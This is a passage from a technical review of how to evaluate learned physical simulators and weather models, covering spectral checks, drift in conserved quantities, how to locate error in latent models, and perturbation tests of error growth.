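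*Scale-Aware Learning of Chaotic Dynamics on Unstructured Meshes via Binned Spectral Losses* (2026) warns that a plausible-looking flow can still have its energy at the wrong scales. An ordinary Fourier transform doesn't apply on an irregular mesh, so the paper uses the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian in place of waves and groups them into 24 bands.

A correct spectrum doesn't prove that the flow is correct either, because it doesn't show where the waves are or how energy moves between scales. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four weather models that use random noise to produce a range of forecasts. FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and GenCast had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not transfer it from small scales to large ones as expected. Plotting how the energy at each scale had changed since the start of the forecast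 revealed the problem.

In AIFS-ENS and GenCast, energy built up at small scales, and Chen and colleagues suggest that spatially independent noise may be the cause. NeuralGCM-ENS, which uses spatially correlated noise, came closest to the right transfer but had too little small-scale energy. The comparison is only weak evidence about which noise pattern to use, because the models differ in many other ways and all the forecasts started on the same date.

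### Drifting conserved quantities

Some quantities should stay constant throughout a rollout, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum or the mass of fluid in a closed tank. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports a pendulum model whose mean squared rollout error was 0.00034 but whose energy varied 36,000 times as much as in the true trajectories. The ratio is so large partly because the true energy hardly varies, so dividing the energy drift by the energy itself gives a more useful number.

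The test needs to run as long as the intended rollout. In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026), a network trained with a strong penalty on energy errors had the lowest energy error of all models at 100 and 500 steps, but after that its drift grew without limit. A model built to conserve a learned energy also drifted somewhat, because the learned energy was not exactly the true one, but its drift stayed bounded.

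An engineer can sometimes correct the drift in latent space. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) finds that a version of Dreamer trained on pendulum videos learned a latent quantity that behaved like energy. Holding this quantity constant during rollouts improved the predictions of every model trained on a frictionless pendulum. With friction, the energy should fall, so the test is whether it falls at the true rate. If it falls too fast, and faster still in models trained with more noise, the noise is probably damping the motion.

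### Errors in the wrong part of a latent model

Latent-state noise can't repair a poor decoder. To find out which part of a latent simulator causes the error, take a held-out trajectory x(n), encode its true states as z(n), run a rollout ẑ(n) from the first one, and compare:

| Comparison | What it measures | What to improve if it is large |
|---|---|---|
| x(n) and D(z(n)) | Reconstruction error | The encoder and decoder, or the range of their training data |
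| z(n+1) and P(z(n)) | Fresh latent error at each step | The predicting network or its training data |
| D(z(n)) and D(ẑ(n)) | Effect of the rollout on the decoded field | The noise, or unrolled training |
| The previous difference, divided by the distance from z(n) to ẑ(n) | Sensitivity of the decoder | The decoder, by adding noise to its input in training |

Decoder sensitivity matters because it multiplies every latent error. The error bounds in *mLaSDI* (2025) and *MotionCore* (2026) both include it as the decoder's Lipschitz constant. This constant depends on the scale of the latent state, so it can be compared between models only after rescaling.

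Zhang and Jo (2026), in *Analysis of Error Propagation in Autoencoder-Based Reduced-Order Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, found opposite causes of error in two systems. In one, the two-dimensional Burgers equation, which describes steepening waves, encoding and decoding the true states gave an error of 0.115 and a full rollout gave 0.114, so a more accurate prediction network could hardly have helped. This reconstruction error was only 0.043 on the training period, and enlarging the latent state from 8 to 32 values brought no improvement. The autoencoder's main weakness was therefore probably that it generalised poorly to later times.

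On the Gray–Scott equations, which describe reacting chemicals that form patterns, the predicting network could amplify latent errors about 50-fold over several steps. Zhang and Jo found that training on rollouts of every length up to the maximum, instead of only the longest, cut the average field error from 0.340 to 0.159. The potential amplification fell only from about 52-fold to 42-fold, while the new latent error fell from 6.7 to 4.3, so most of the gain seems to have come from more accurate steps.

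Limiting the size of the training updates reduced the amplification to about 15-fold and gave the smallest latent rollout error, but the average field error was 0.165, slightly worse than with rollouts of every length. A smaller latent error doesn't guarantee a more accurate field, so models should be compared after decoding.

In the aerosol simulator of Tang and colleagues, the reconstruction error was 4.9 times the additional error from the rollout, so better noise could have improved the decoded result only slightly. That ratio can't be converted into percentages of the total error, because the two errors can partly cancel. For example, if reconstruction raises a value by 0.05 and the rollout lowers it by 0.03, the total error is 0.02.

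### The perturb-and-recover test

Both input-space and latent-space simulators can be too sensitive or not sensitive enough to small changes. To measure this:

1. Take a true state and make a slightly disturbed copy, for example by changing it by 0.1% of the data's spread.
2. Run the conventional solver from both states and record the distance between the two results at every step.
3. Run the learned simulator from the same two states. If it works in latent space, encode them first and decode the results.
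4. Divide each distance by the distance at the start, and compare the growth in the learned simulator with the growth in the true system. For a latent simulator, use the distance between the two decoded starting states, because the encoder may remove part of the disturbance.
5. Repeat from many states and in many directions, and stop each comparison before the distances approach the normal spread of the data.

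Comparing two rollouts of the same simulator from slightly different starting states separates the amplification of existing errors from the new errors made at each step, because much of the new error is the same in both rollouts. If the true system damps disturbances, the learned simulator should damp them at the same rate. In a chaotic system, the difference between the rollouts should grow as fast as it would in the true system.

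Suppose a small difference of 0.001 grows by 10% per step in a chaotic system. Three models might give these results:

| | Growth factor per step | Difference after 10 steps | Difference after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True system | 1.10 | 0.0026 | 0.017 |
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Model B | 1.09 | 0.0024 | 0.013 |
| Model C | 1.20 | 0.0062 | 0.24 |

Model B is close to the truth. Model C amplifies errors too much, and suitable noise might help it. Model A looks the most stable, but it shrinks differences that the true system enlarges, so its forecasts from slightly different starting points would agree and give a false impression of certainty. Too much training noise can produce a model like this.

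The direction of the disturbance matters because a random disturbance soon turns towards the direction of fastest growth. The first few steps therefore give the most information about the directions in which differences shrink, which noise tends to distort first. *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents* (2017) measured Lyapunov exponents, the long-run growth rates of small differences, in reservoir computers trained on noisy data. The positive exponents stayed accurate, but the negative ones became too negative, so differences shrank too quickly in the models. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) likewise finds that ordinary training on noisier data gives inaccurate exponents, especially negative ones.

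Rounding errors can spoil the test when the disturbance is tiny. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that lower numerical precision on the same graphics chips made differences between weather forecasts grow noticeably faster. They checked their setup by running it with no disturbance, which should give no difference. A simulator that uses random numbers also needs the same random seed in both runs.

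The same study shows that a model with the wrong growth rate can still make better forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on a chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, had a growth rate about an eighth of the true one, but it predicted the slow variables with about a seventh of the error of a network trained on all variables at the shortest time step. They argue that it learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapid error growth.

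They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, a weather model with separate versions for different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days, although error growth in the one-hour version was closer to that of a conventional weather model. Ordinary compounding error may explain part of the gap, because the one-hour version makes 24 times as many predictions for the same forecast length. Slow error growth can be an advantage for a single forecast of large-scale weather, but a simulator needs the true growth rate if it has to estimate uncertainty or reproduce the system's sensitivity to its starting state.
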